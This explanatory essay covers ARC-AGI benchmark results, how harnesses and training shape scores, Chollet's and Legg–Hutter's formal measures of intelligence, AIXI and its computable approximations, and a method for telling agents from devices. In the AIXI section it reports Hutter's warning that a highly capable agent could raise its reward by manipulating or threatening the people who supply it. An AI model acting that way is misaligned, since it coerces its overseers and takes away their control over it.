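Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. In the competition, where systems run on limited hardware, the best score was 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

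### The model or the setup around it

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to pass it each game screen and send back its moves. The Decoder reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

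Both have a point, but a model that can't recall why it made its last move is at a clear disadvantage in a game about learning from experience. ARC Prize now reports results both with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes, and with a provider's adapter, which also preserves its reasoning. The choice affects the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, but with adapters Astra scores 100% and Fable 97.72%. Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with one setup and 49.8% with the other. The test is therefore not a very reliable measure of the model alone.

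A harness can also contain the developer's knowledge of the games. In one of the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around other games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The launch paper cites this as a reason to exclude special harnesses from the official leaderboard, since the aim is to measure the system's intelligence and not its designers'.

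### When training covers the test

Keeping tasks hidden stops a model from memorising the answers but not from practising on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new grid tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The launch paper for *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that this can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the space of possible tasks so densely that a model has little left to adapt to. The foundation believes that something like this happened to both earlier versions, intentionally or not. While solving a task, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt did not mention ARC or the colours.

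The formula is most useful here because it explains how Chollet's measure can fall while the benchmark score rises: practice on millions of similar puzzles increases P and reduces GD. But the formula cannot correct the score, because nobody can calculate how much of GPT-6.2's 95.8% comes from prior knowledge.

Some researchers limit the priors directly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, and argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated for systems that learn from so little data. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) lists ARC-AGI-1 scores of about 45% for a network with only 7 million parameters and roughly 20–34% for CompressARC, which treats each puzzle as a compression problem. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program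 scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task, although it relies on hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge, which are also priors. These systems all rank low by score. Some might rank much higher on Chollet's formula, but no one can work out that ranking.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) combined a large open model with many separate improvements to its training, memory and speed, and scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. A competition score alone cannot show how much of such a result came from the system's ability to learn and how much from careful engineering.

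### Would the benchmark exist without the formula?

The formal work plausibly shaped the benchmark. The 2019 paper presents ARC as an application of guidelines based on the definition, and ARC's main design choices match the definition's terms. The tasks need few priors, each gives the test-taker little experience, and their rules are ones the test-taker has not seen before.

In 2019, Chollet suggested an interactive version of ARC in which a test-taker could request new examples, propose solutions and receive feedback until it could solve the task reliably. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. He called this a more direct measure of intelligence as his paper formally defines it. ARC-AGI-3 differs in detail but also scores players on how much interaction they need.

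*ARC-AGI-3* also uses program length to check that its games are different enough. It treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Two games with 400-line solutions would fail the check if a joint program needed 400 lines or fewer. This is a practical version of measuring how much information two objects share. Taken literally, the check is very lenient, because a program that solves both games cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either one. With the shortest possible programs, only practically identical games would fail.

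The case against the formula's influence is stronger. Nobody had to calculate any of its terms to build the puzzles, and the informal argument leads to the same design. If developers can raise a system's skill by adding knowledge and data, a good test should use unfamiliar tasks that need little of either. Psychologists had long used abstract puzzles for similar reasons, and the C-test had already combined them with algorithmic complexity. ARC Prize introduces its definition with the words "More formally", but then gives Chollet's one-sentence summary without any mathematics.

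The foundation made three choices in its equation for scoring ARC-AGI-3, none of which follows from Chollet's formula. It started with a metric from robot navigation that combines success with path length. It then squared the result to separate near-human play from inefficient play, and weighted later levels more heavily because early ones are easy.

The formula probably helped Chollet state precisely what a test should control, and it may have led to the idea of scoring by interaction. But he could have designed ARC-AGI-1 from the one-sentence definition alone, and the later versions were made mainly because AI systems had mastered the earlier ones. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test for the invention of new ideas, which has no separate term in the formula.

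## AIXI and the programs that approximate it

Unlike Chollet's formula, Legg and Hutter's measure comes with a description of the best possible agent, AIXI, which Hutter had introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

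### The formula

AIXI predicts with a mixture, ξ, of all the environments:

ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × μ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ), over all environments μ

Each a is an action, and each e is the observation and reward that follow it. The last factor is the probability that environment μ gives those responses to those actions. The weights are the same as in Υ.

In round t, AIXI chooses the action

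aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

Here m is the last round. Each Σ covers the possible responses in one round, and the max after it picks the best action for the next. The calculation works backwards from the last round, weighting each response by its probability. AIXI needs no separate rule for learning because ξ includes the past actions and responses, so an environment that gave those responses a low probability adds little to the sum.

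### One decision with two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, A with a complexity of 5 bits and B with 6. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/64, so AIXI initially assigns probability 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. The agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while the right lever gives 0 in A and 1 in B.

With one round to go, the left lever is better, because the right one pays only 1/3 on average. With three rounds to go, pulling the right lever also provides information. If it pays 1, the environment must be B, and the agent can collect 3 in total. If it pays nothing, the agent switches to the left lever and collects 1. Starting on the right therefore averages 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.67, compared with 1.5 for starting on the left.

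| Rounds left | Best total after starting on the left | Best total after starting on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

AIXI therefore explores when the expected reward from the information exceeds the reward given up to get it, even though it has no separate rule for exploration. The full agent does the same calculation with infinitely many environments.

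### The sense in which AIXI is perfect

Since an agent's Υ equals its expected reward in the mixture ξ, AIXI has the highest Υ by definition, provided Υ and AIXI add up rewards in the same way.

AIXI is optimal only on average across environments. In the three-round example, it earns 1 in environment A, while an agent that always pulls the left lever earns 1.5.

AIXI also learns to predict quickly. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, reproduce a proof that its expected squared prediction errors, summed over an unlimited future, total at most K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the true environment. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69. The bound covers only the actions AIXI takes, so AIXI may never learn what an untried action would do. This is how a dogmatic prior can keep it doing nothing forever.

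For this reason AIXI may never reach the best possible behaviour. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that applies to every agent that does not randomise, including AIXI. On a scale from 0 to 1, no such agent can guarantee that it will end up less than 1/4 below the best achievable value in every environment. But if some policy can learn to do as well as possible in every environment of a restricted class, an AIXI that considers only that class will too. Such a policy exists, for example, for some classes where every mistake is reversible.

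The definition also ignores computing time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of RSA encryption, which is secure because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. A program that factors them slowly is short, so AIXI would need very little information to learn how to decrypt messages. Hutter also warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent could increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it, so an agent that is perfect at obtaining reward, as AIXI is, may not do what its designers wanted.

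### How far beyond computation

Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever reference machine is used to define AIXI. If one could, another program could run an environment that simulates AIXI and gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives the full reward forever.

AIXI would follow its own policy in this environment and earn nothing, so its expected reward would fall toward zero. But the environment starts with some weight w in the mixture, and that weight never falls, because the environment has predicted every response correctly. Deviating from the policy must therefore have an expected reward of at least w. Eventually AIXI's expected reward would be below w even though a better action was available, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

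Leike and Hutter measure how uncomputable AIXI is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the oracle a program would need to solve them. Ordinary programs can solve the problems at level 1. Level 2 requires a halting oracle and contains exactly the limit computable problems. Level 3 requires an oracle for the halting problem of programs that have a halting oracle, and so on.

The table gives levels that suffice for each agent. The last column is for versions that may fall short of the best expected reward by a small amount, ε.

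| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with an unlimited future, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an unlimited future, revised definition | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| An agent that knows the true environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |

Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable (level 2 of the arithmetical hierarchy) on some reference machines, even if its actions need only be within ε of optimal. A program that keeps revising its guess at AIXI's next action may therefore never settle on one.

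One cause is ties. In the lever example with two rounds left, both levers are worth exactly 1. A program that approximates the two values might get 0.998 and 0.997, then 0.9991 and 0.9993, and keep switching between the levers forever. Accepting any action within ε of the best removes this problem.

The other cause is that some programs in the mixture stop responding after a while, as if the world had ended. The original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. An agent using it would therefore choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless future with no rewards over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives. This leads to more sensible choices and is easier to approximate, since looking further ahead can only add to the total.

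Together, these two changes give a limit computable version of AIXI that is within ε of optimal, and ε can shrink towards zero over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a limit computable agent that explores more than AIXI and satisfies a weak form of long-run optimality. Neither agent could run in practice, because there is no way to tell when the current guess is good enough to act on.

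As the last row of the table shows, an agent that knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal action, though perhaps very slowly. Planning is therefore computable but intractable, and AIXI is uncomputable because it learns from a mixture of all environments.

### AIXItl: a computable agent nobody can run

Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, which limits programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. In every round, AIXItl runs all the programs it has kept and takes the action with the highest estimate. The program with the most inflated estimate would always be chosen under this rule, so before the first round AIXItl searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate their reward.

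Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate of its future reward is at least as high as that of any program within the same length and time limits, provided a short enough proof shows that the program never overestimates its reward. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof, or that can't compute a high enough estimate in time.

Each round takes about t × 2^l steps. Suppose l is 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, and t is a million. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The initial search for proofs would typically take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter acknowledges that the construction moves the problem of AI to a different level without offering a practical solution.

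### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues made MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that could run on ordinary computers. It replaces AIXI's uncomputable mixture with context tree weighting (CTW) and its exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search (MC). The program, also called MC-AIXI, later scored highest in the long trials of the AIQ test but not in the short ones.

A context tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from the most recent bits. Each branch ends in counts of how often a 0 or a 1 came next. A small tree might have one branch for when the last bit was 1 and two for when it was 0, depending on the bit before it. There are 5 possible trees that use at most the last two bits, 26 that use at most the last three, and 458,330 that use at most the last five.

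Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all these trees and gives smaller trees more weight. With a limit of two bits, the tree that uses no past bits has a weight of 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. The method computes the overall average without listing the trees, by averaging two predictions at each branching point, one that uses only the past bits considered so far and one that also uses earlier bits. The work per bit grows only in proportion to the number of past bits the trees can use.

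The agent plans by using these predictions to simulate possible futures. It simulates promising actions more often but still tries the others occasionally. As the number of simulations grows, its estimates of the actions' values converge to those that an exhaustive search would give under the same predictions.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks and a version of Pac-Man. The table shows the resources needed for optimal or nearly optimal play on the small tasks.

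| Task | Rounds of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
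| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent achieved the best possible average score, 0.25. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors against the random moves and paper after losing to rock. Scissors breaks even on average against random moves, but it loses to rock a third of the time, which makes the next round a certain win. A quarter of all rounds are therefore certain wins, and the rest average zero. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056.

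The agent matched or beat two competing programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all the small tasks where a comparison was possible. However, most of the tasks required little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much simpler planner, the scores barely changed on six of the eight tasks. The main exception was the extended tiger task, where one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down, but has to stand up before it can open a door. With the simpler planner, its average reward on this task fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

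Pac-Man was much harder, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and hints about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It improved with more experience and more search.

The agent loses much of AIXI's generality, although *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier paper on the same approach, argues that it largely preserves it. In Pac-Man the trees used at most the last 96 bits, and each round takes 26 bits, so the agent's predictions depended on fewer than four rounds. A program that gives a reward in every hundredth round is very short, and AIXI would soon discover the pattern. Trees that look back only four rounds cannot represent it unless the observations contain a counter. Veness and colleagues say that it would be unrealistic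 to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

The agent also could not rely on AIXI's way of exploring. It could plan only 2 to 12 rounds ahead, which is often too few to benefit from new information, so its designers made it take random actions while it was learning.

Later versions used richer models. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng, for example, kept a form of context tree weighting but applied it to features written in formal logic rather than to raw bits, and used the agent to control simulated epidemics. This helps with structured environments, but someone has to choose the language for describing the features.

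### Predicting instead of planning

Tree search starts again in every round and discards most of its work. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that instead learns the results of planning. It combines AIXI's mixture of environments with a mixture of policies that predicts the agent's own future actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards.

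In the lever example, suppose three rounds remain and Self-AIXI predicts that it will pull the left lever in the last two, whatever happens. Starting on the right is then worth 1/3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.33, less than the 1.5 from pulling left three times, so it starts on the left and learns nothing. AIXI would start on the right because it can plan to use what it learns. Self-AIXI has to improve gradually, by taking slightly better actions than it predicted and then learning to predict those.

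Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. The proof assumes that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI, and that the agent's shortfall is not much larger on paths it doesn't take than on those it does. They conjecture that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee consider the proof's assumptions unjustified and replace the second by making the agent occasionally act at random. In the experiments, a practical version of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

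Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, learns to predict the total reward over the next H rounds directly from the history and the next action, without modeling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Kim and Lee describe it as the first agent without a model of the environment to be proven near-optimal in general environments.

AIQI's guarantee is in one respect stronger than AIXI's, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. In the long run, its expected reward is within ε of the best achievable from its current position. If that position follows a disaster, even the best policy may achieve nothing, so it is easy to match. An agent that tries everything will eventually try whatever is fatal, and Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents with the strict form of this kind of guarantee are certain to die.

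AIXI is better than AIQI at learning from others. If AIQI watches a player who usually spoils a strong opening, it learns that the opening leads to low rewards and avoids it. AIXI can instead work out what it would achieve by playing the rest of the game well.

The theorems often don't cover the programs that people have tested. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round and AIQI should end up within 0.1 of the best value, Kim and Lee's theorem requires the agent to predict rewards 66 rounds ahead, distinguish at least 1,000 levels of total reward, and act at random in at most one round in a thousand. In their experiments, the agent looked 2 to 12 rounds ahead, distinguished 9 or 13 levels, and acted at random at least 1% of the time. With 9 levels, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the permitted error would exceed the whole scale.

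The experiments are therefore separate evidence. In the same computing time, AIQI with context trees earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the older agent's tasks: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. To save time, Kim and Lee cut the number of simulations for MC-AIXI-CTW on the grid and stopped it after 10,000 rounds, while AIQI ran for 100,000. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can still play optimally with far more computation. The comparison shows that AIQI needs less computation on small tasks, but it doesn't show that AIQI learns better per round.

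For a long time, researchers did little experimental work on most agents in this family. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter contrasted the many theorems about these agents' optimality with the absence of experiments.

Neural networks can also replace the mixture. In 2024, a team led by Jordi Grau-Moya trained networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. A network that predicted this data perfectly would match Solomonoff's universal prior, apart from the effect of time limits on the programs. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned helped them predict other kinds of sequence. But real networks are finite and their training is imperfect, so nobody knows how close they come to the ideal. They also approximate only AIXI's predictions, not its choice of actions.

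### An agent outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's uncomputability causes a problem in the definition itself. The mixture contains only environments that programs can generate. No program can generate AIXI's behaviour, so the mixture generally excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game, each faces an opponent to which it assigns zero probability, and the bound on prediction errors no longer applies. Game theorists say that such a player's beliefs lack a "grain of truth".

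Limiting computing time is not enough to let an agent like AIXI include itself among its hypotheses. AIXItl considers programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per round, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per round itself, so it is too slow to be one of them.

The definition also separates the agent from the world, which can affect the agent only through observations and rewards. Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and then never receives another reward. It cannot learn from this mistake, so he concludes that such robots need some built-in abilities to survive.

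Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the separation in 2012 with a definition that they called space-time embedded intelligence. In their version, the agent is a program stored in the world, and the world runs it:

π* = arg max (expected utility of the world's future if π is in it at the start), over all programs π of at most l bits

The world may run the program slowly, alter it or delete it. A program that takes a billion years to choose an action will score badly, because the world keeps changing in the meantime. The measure therefore includes the effects of damage and computing time, which AIXI leaves out. But someone must choose a probability for every possible world and a utility for every future, and the measure gives no method for finding the best program.

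### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, deal with the missing grain of truth. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", even if the program consults the oracle.

A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes of self-reference because it can answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold in the query. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if it is "yes". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

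If the mixture contains every environment that a program with this oracle can generate, then a program with the same oracle can also run the best agent for that mixture. The agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain copies of itself. Catt and colleagues credit this result to Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops a limit-computable version and applies it to Self-AIXI.

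Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle for AIQI. They prove that several AIQI agents playing against one another eventually reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. But no computer can run a reflective oracle, so this solves the problem only in theory, and practical agents still lack a model of equally capable agents.

### Agents that predict themselves

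*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents' hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes both the agent's own actions and its environment. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 or 2 more points whatever the other player does, so defecting is the standard choice in game theory. But if an agent expects a similar opponent to make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9, its expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting. With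 these scores, the agent cooperates if the probability of a match is above 5/7.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor leads agents to expect others to be similar to them. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. The universal prior therefore favours universes with similar agents. They also prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal under its own beliefs, including beliefs about its similarity to the others. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices that no agent makes.

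Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, so it recommends cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and one player's choice does not cause the other's. Even closely related agents can differ in which theory they follow. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that defining Self-AIXI's expected rewards differently would turn it from an evidential reasoner into a kind of causal one.

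Υ favours the causal side in a single game because it keeps each environment fixed when comparing agents. If an environment contains a copy of a cooperative agent, that copy still cooperates when a defector takes the test. The defector then scores 5 and the cooperative agent 3, although two cooperative agents would do better together than two defectors.

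## Agents and devices: comparing two descriptions of one behaviour

Υ can score anything that sends actions, including a rule that always does nothing. It rates how well a system performs but does not help determine whether the system is an agent.

### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that whether a system is an agent depends on which way of explaining it works best. We can predict a system from the laws of physics and what it is made of, which he called the physical stance, or by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. He also described a design stance, in which we predict an object from what its designer made it to do.

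*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is easier to describe by its goal. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts a lot.

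### Two mixtures and a probability

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. A device can be any input-output rule, such as "turn right at a wall", so this description is broader than Dennett's physical stance. They leave out the design stance.

Nobody knows beforehand which device or which goal to consider, so each side is a weighted average of many candidates:

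M_d = Σ w_d × (probability that device d gives to the observed actions), over all devices d

M_g = Σ w_u × (probability that an agent with goal u gives to them), over all goals u

All these probabilities take the system's observations as given. The agents are not perfectly rational. Each takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If both sides start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

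P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose the agent description gives each of ten moves a probability of 0.9, and the device description gives each a probability of 0.7. The ten moves together then have a probability of 0.35 under the agent description and 0.028 under the device description, so the odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of "agent". After another ten moves like these, the odds would be about 150 to 1.

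### The universal version and its interpreter

In principle, the devices could include every computable input-output rule, with a weight of 2^-l for a program of l bits, as in Solomonoff's universal prior. For the agents, Orseau and colleagues suggest putting the same kind of prior on reward functions and "inverting" AIXI. The inverted version infers which reward functions would explain an agent's actions, whereas AIXI works out actions from a given reward function. Both the device and agent calculations are uncomputable.

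Even with unlimited computing power, there would be a problem related to the invariance theorem. A program that reads a goal and plans how to achieve it is itself a device. If this interpreter is c bits long, every agent with an l-bit goal also appears among the devices, as a program of about l + c bits. It follows that

M_d ≥ 2^-c × M_g

so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1. (Strictly, this applies only if a program can do the agent's planning, which is not true of AIXI itself.) With a 500-bit interpreter the limit hardly matters. But on a reference machine where a 3-bit instruction calls a built-in planner, the probability of "agent" can never rise above 8/9, however long the system keeps chasing its goal. The limit depends on the machine and has nothing to do with the system.

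Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior for devices, which assigns lower probability to programs that take longer to run. If the interpreter needed a trillion steps to plan its moves, a simple speed prior would add a penalty of about 40 bits, making it much harder to pass off an agent as a device.

This creates the opposite problem, because the agent side is still not penalized for its planning. Any device can be redescribed as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, the paper proposes lowering the weight of an l-bit goal from 2^-l to, for example, 2^-2l, which makes the weight of a 20-bit goal about a million times smaller.

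The theory does not determine the size of this correction, so someone has to set the balance between the two descriptions by hand. The correction penalises a real but complicated goal as heavily as an artificial one of the same length, and it could decide the result in borderline cases.

Behaviour is easy to redescribe in this way. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that for any system that does not act at random, there is an imaginary environment with a goal for which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. In their construction, the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it keeps to its actual behaviour. If it ever deviates, it can never succeed again. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors use a similar trap.

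McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the 2018 approach, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), its companion paper, questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. The theorem does not refute the method, because a goal of "do exactly this" has to contain a description of the whole behaviour, and a sensible prior gives such a long goal little weight. But it does mean that the method's results depend mostly on the prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework provides no way to judge which descriptions are better, and that a goal of this kind would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent.

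*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and goals, without comparing how well each stance predicts the system's behaviour.

### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues' calculations were much smaller. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The only possible goals are to reach one of the balloons, and each goal has a weight of 1/4. For each goal, a standard algorithm finds the best moves from every cell.

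A device knows only what is in the cell ahead of it (a wall, nothing or one of the balloons) and which way it last moved. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. A simple formula averages over all of them and over random devices as well. It predicts each move with probability

(times the system has made this move in this situation + 1) / (times it has been in this situation + 4)

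The first time the triangle faces a wall after moving up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it turns left, the probability of turning left the next time is 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

In one experiment, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Each side's score is its negative log likelihood, −ln of the probability it assigns to the whole path, so a lower score means a better prediction. The device side scores 18.16 and the agent side 11.31. The difference is 6.85, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1.

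The agent side's score is the sum of three terms. Not knowing which of the four balloons is the goal adds ln 4 = 1.39. Not knowing the error rate adds ln(T + 1) for an error-free path of T steps. Each tie between two equally good moves adds ln 2 = 0.69. An error-free 19-step path with ten such ties would score 1.39 + 3.00 + 6.93 = 11.3.

The table shows all the published paths, with odds calculated from the two scores.

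| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Switching goals, if agents may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
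| The same path, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the wall-following path, the published posterior probability implies odds of only about 30 million to 1, which doesn't match the two scores, though the posterior and the scores favour the same description.

The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gets much higher odds than the direct path to the magenta balloon. A long, inefficient path can therefore provide more evidence of a goal than a short, optimal one, so the probability does not measure how efficiently a system pursues its goal.

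In the switching experiment, the triangle heads for one balloon, changes course before reaching it and goes to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal would have to make a great many mistakes to move this way, so the device explanation fits better. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). They had good reason to, since psychologists had found that people often change goals midway, but this one modelling decision moved the odds from a trillion to one against "agent" to hundreds of trillions to one in favour.

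Neither description fits the random path well. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either description. Because the method has to divide all of the probability between "agent" and "device", it still gives "device" 92%.

### How far the verdicts depend on the choices

The calculation could not have classified the wall-following triangle as an agent with a goal about walls, because the only kind of goal it included was reaching a balloon. Orseau and colleagues mention the temptation to say "it wants to avoid walls", and reply that a simple reactive rule explains the path. That may well be the better explanation, but their calculation did not compare it with a goal of avoiding walls.

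Adding more goals also has a drawback. With 1,000 equally weighted goals instead of four, the odds for the straight path would fall from 940 to 1 to about 4 to 1 if none of the new goals fitted the path. A fair test would need a large set of goals and a principled way to weight them, which again raises the problem of the uncomputable prior.

The choice of devices matters just as much. The devices in the experiments do not take their position as input. A device that took its position as input could store a whole route, cell by cell. It would predict the first trip badly, but if the triangle kept taking the same route, the device would eventually predict it better than the goal does, because the goal does not determine which of two equally good moves comes next. Moving the balloon would distinguish an agent from such a device, since only the agent would go to the new position. The balloons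 had fixed positions, so the experiments did not include this test.

The experiments also make almost no use of beliefs, which are half of the intentional stance. The general definition allows an agent to be wrong about its environment and to learn, but the agents in the grid know the whole map. A triangle that went to where a balloon used to be would look like a bad agent, although a person would easily understand the mistake.

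*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises a more general difficulty about listing goals. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all three goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and cannot be objective.

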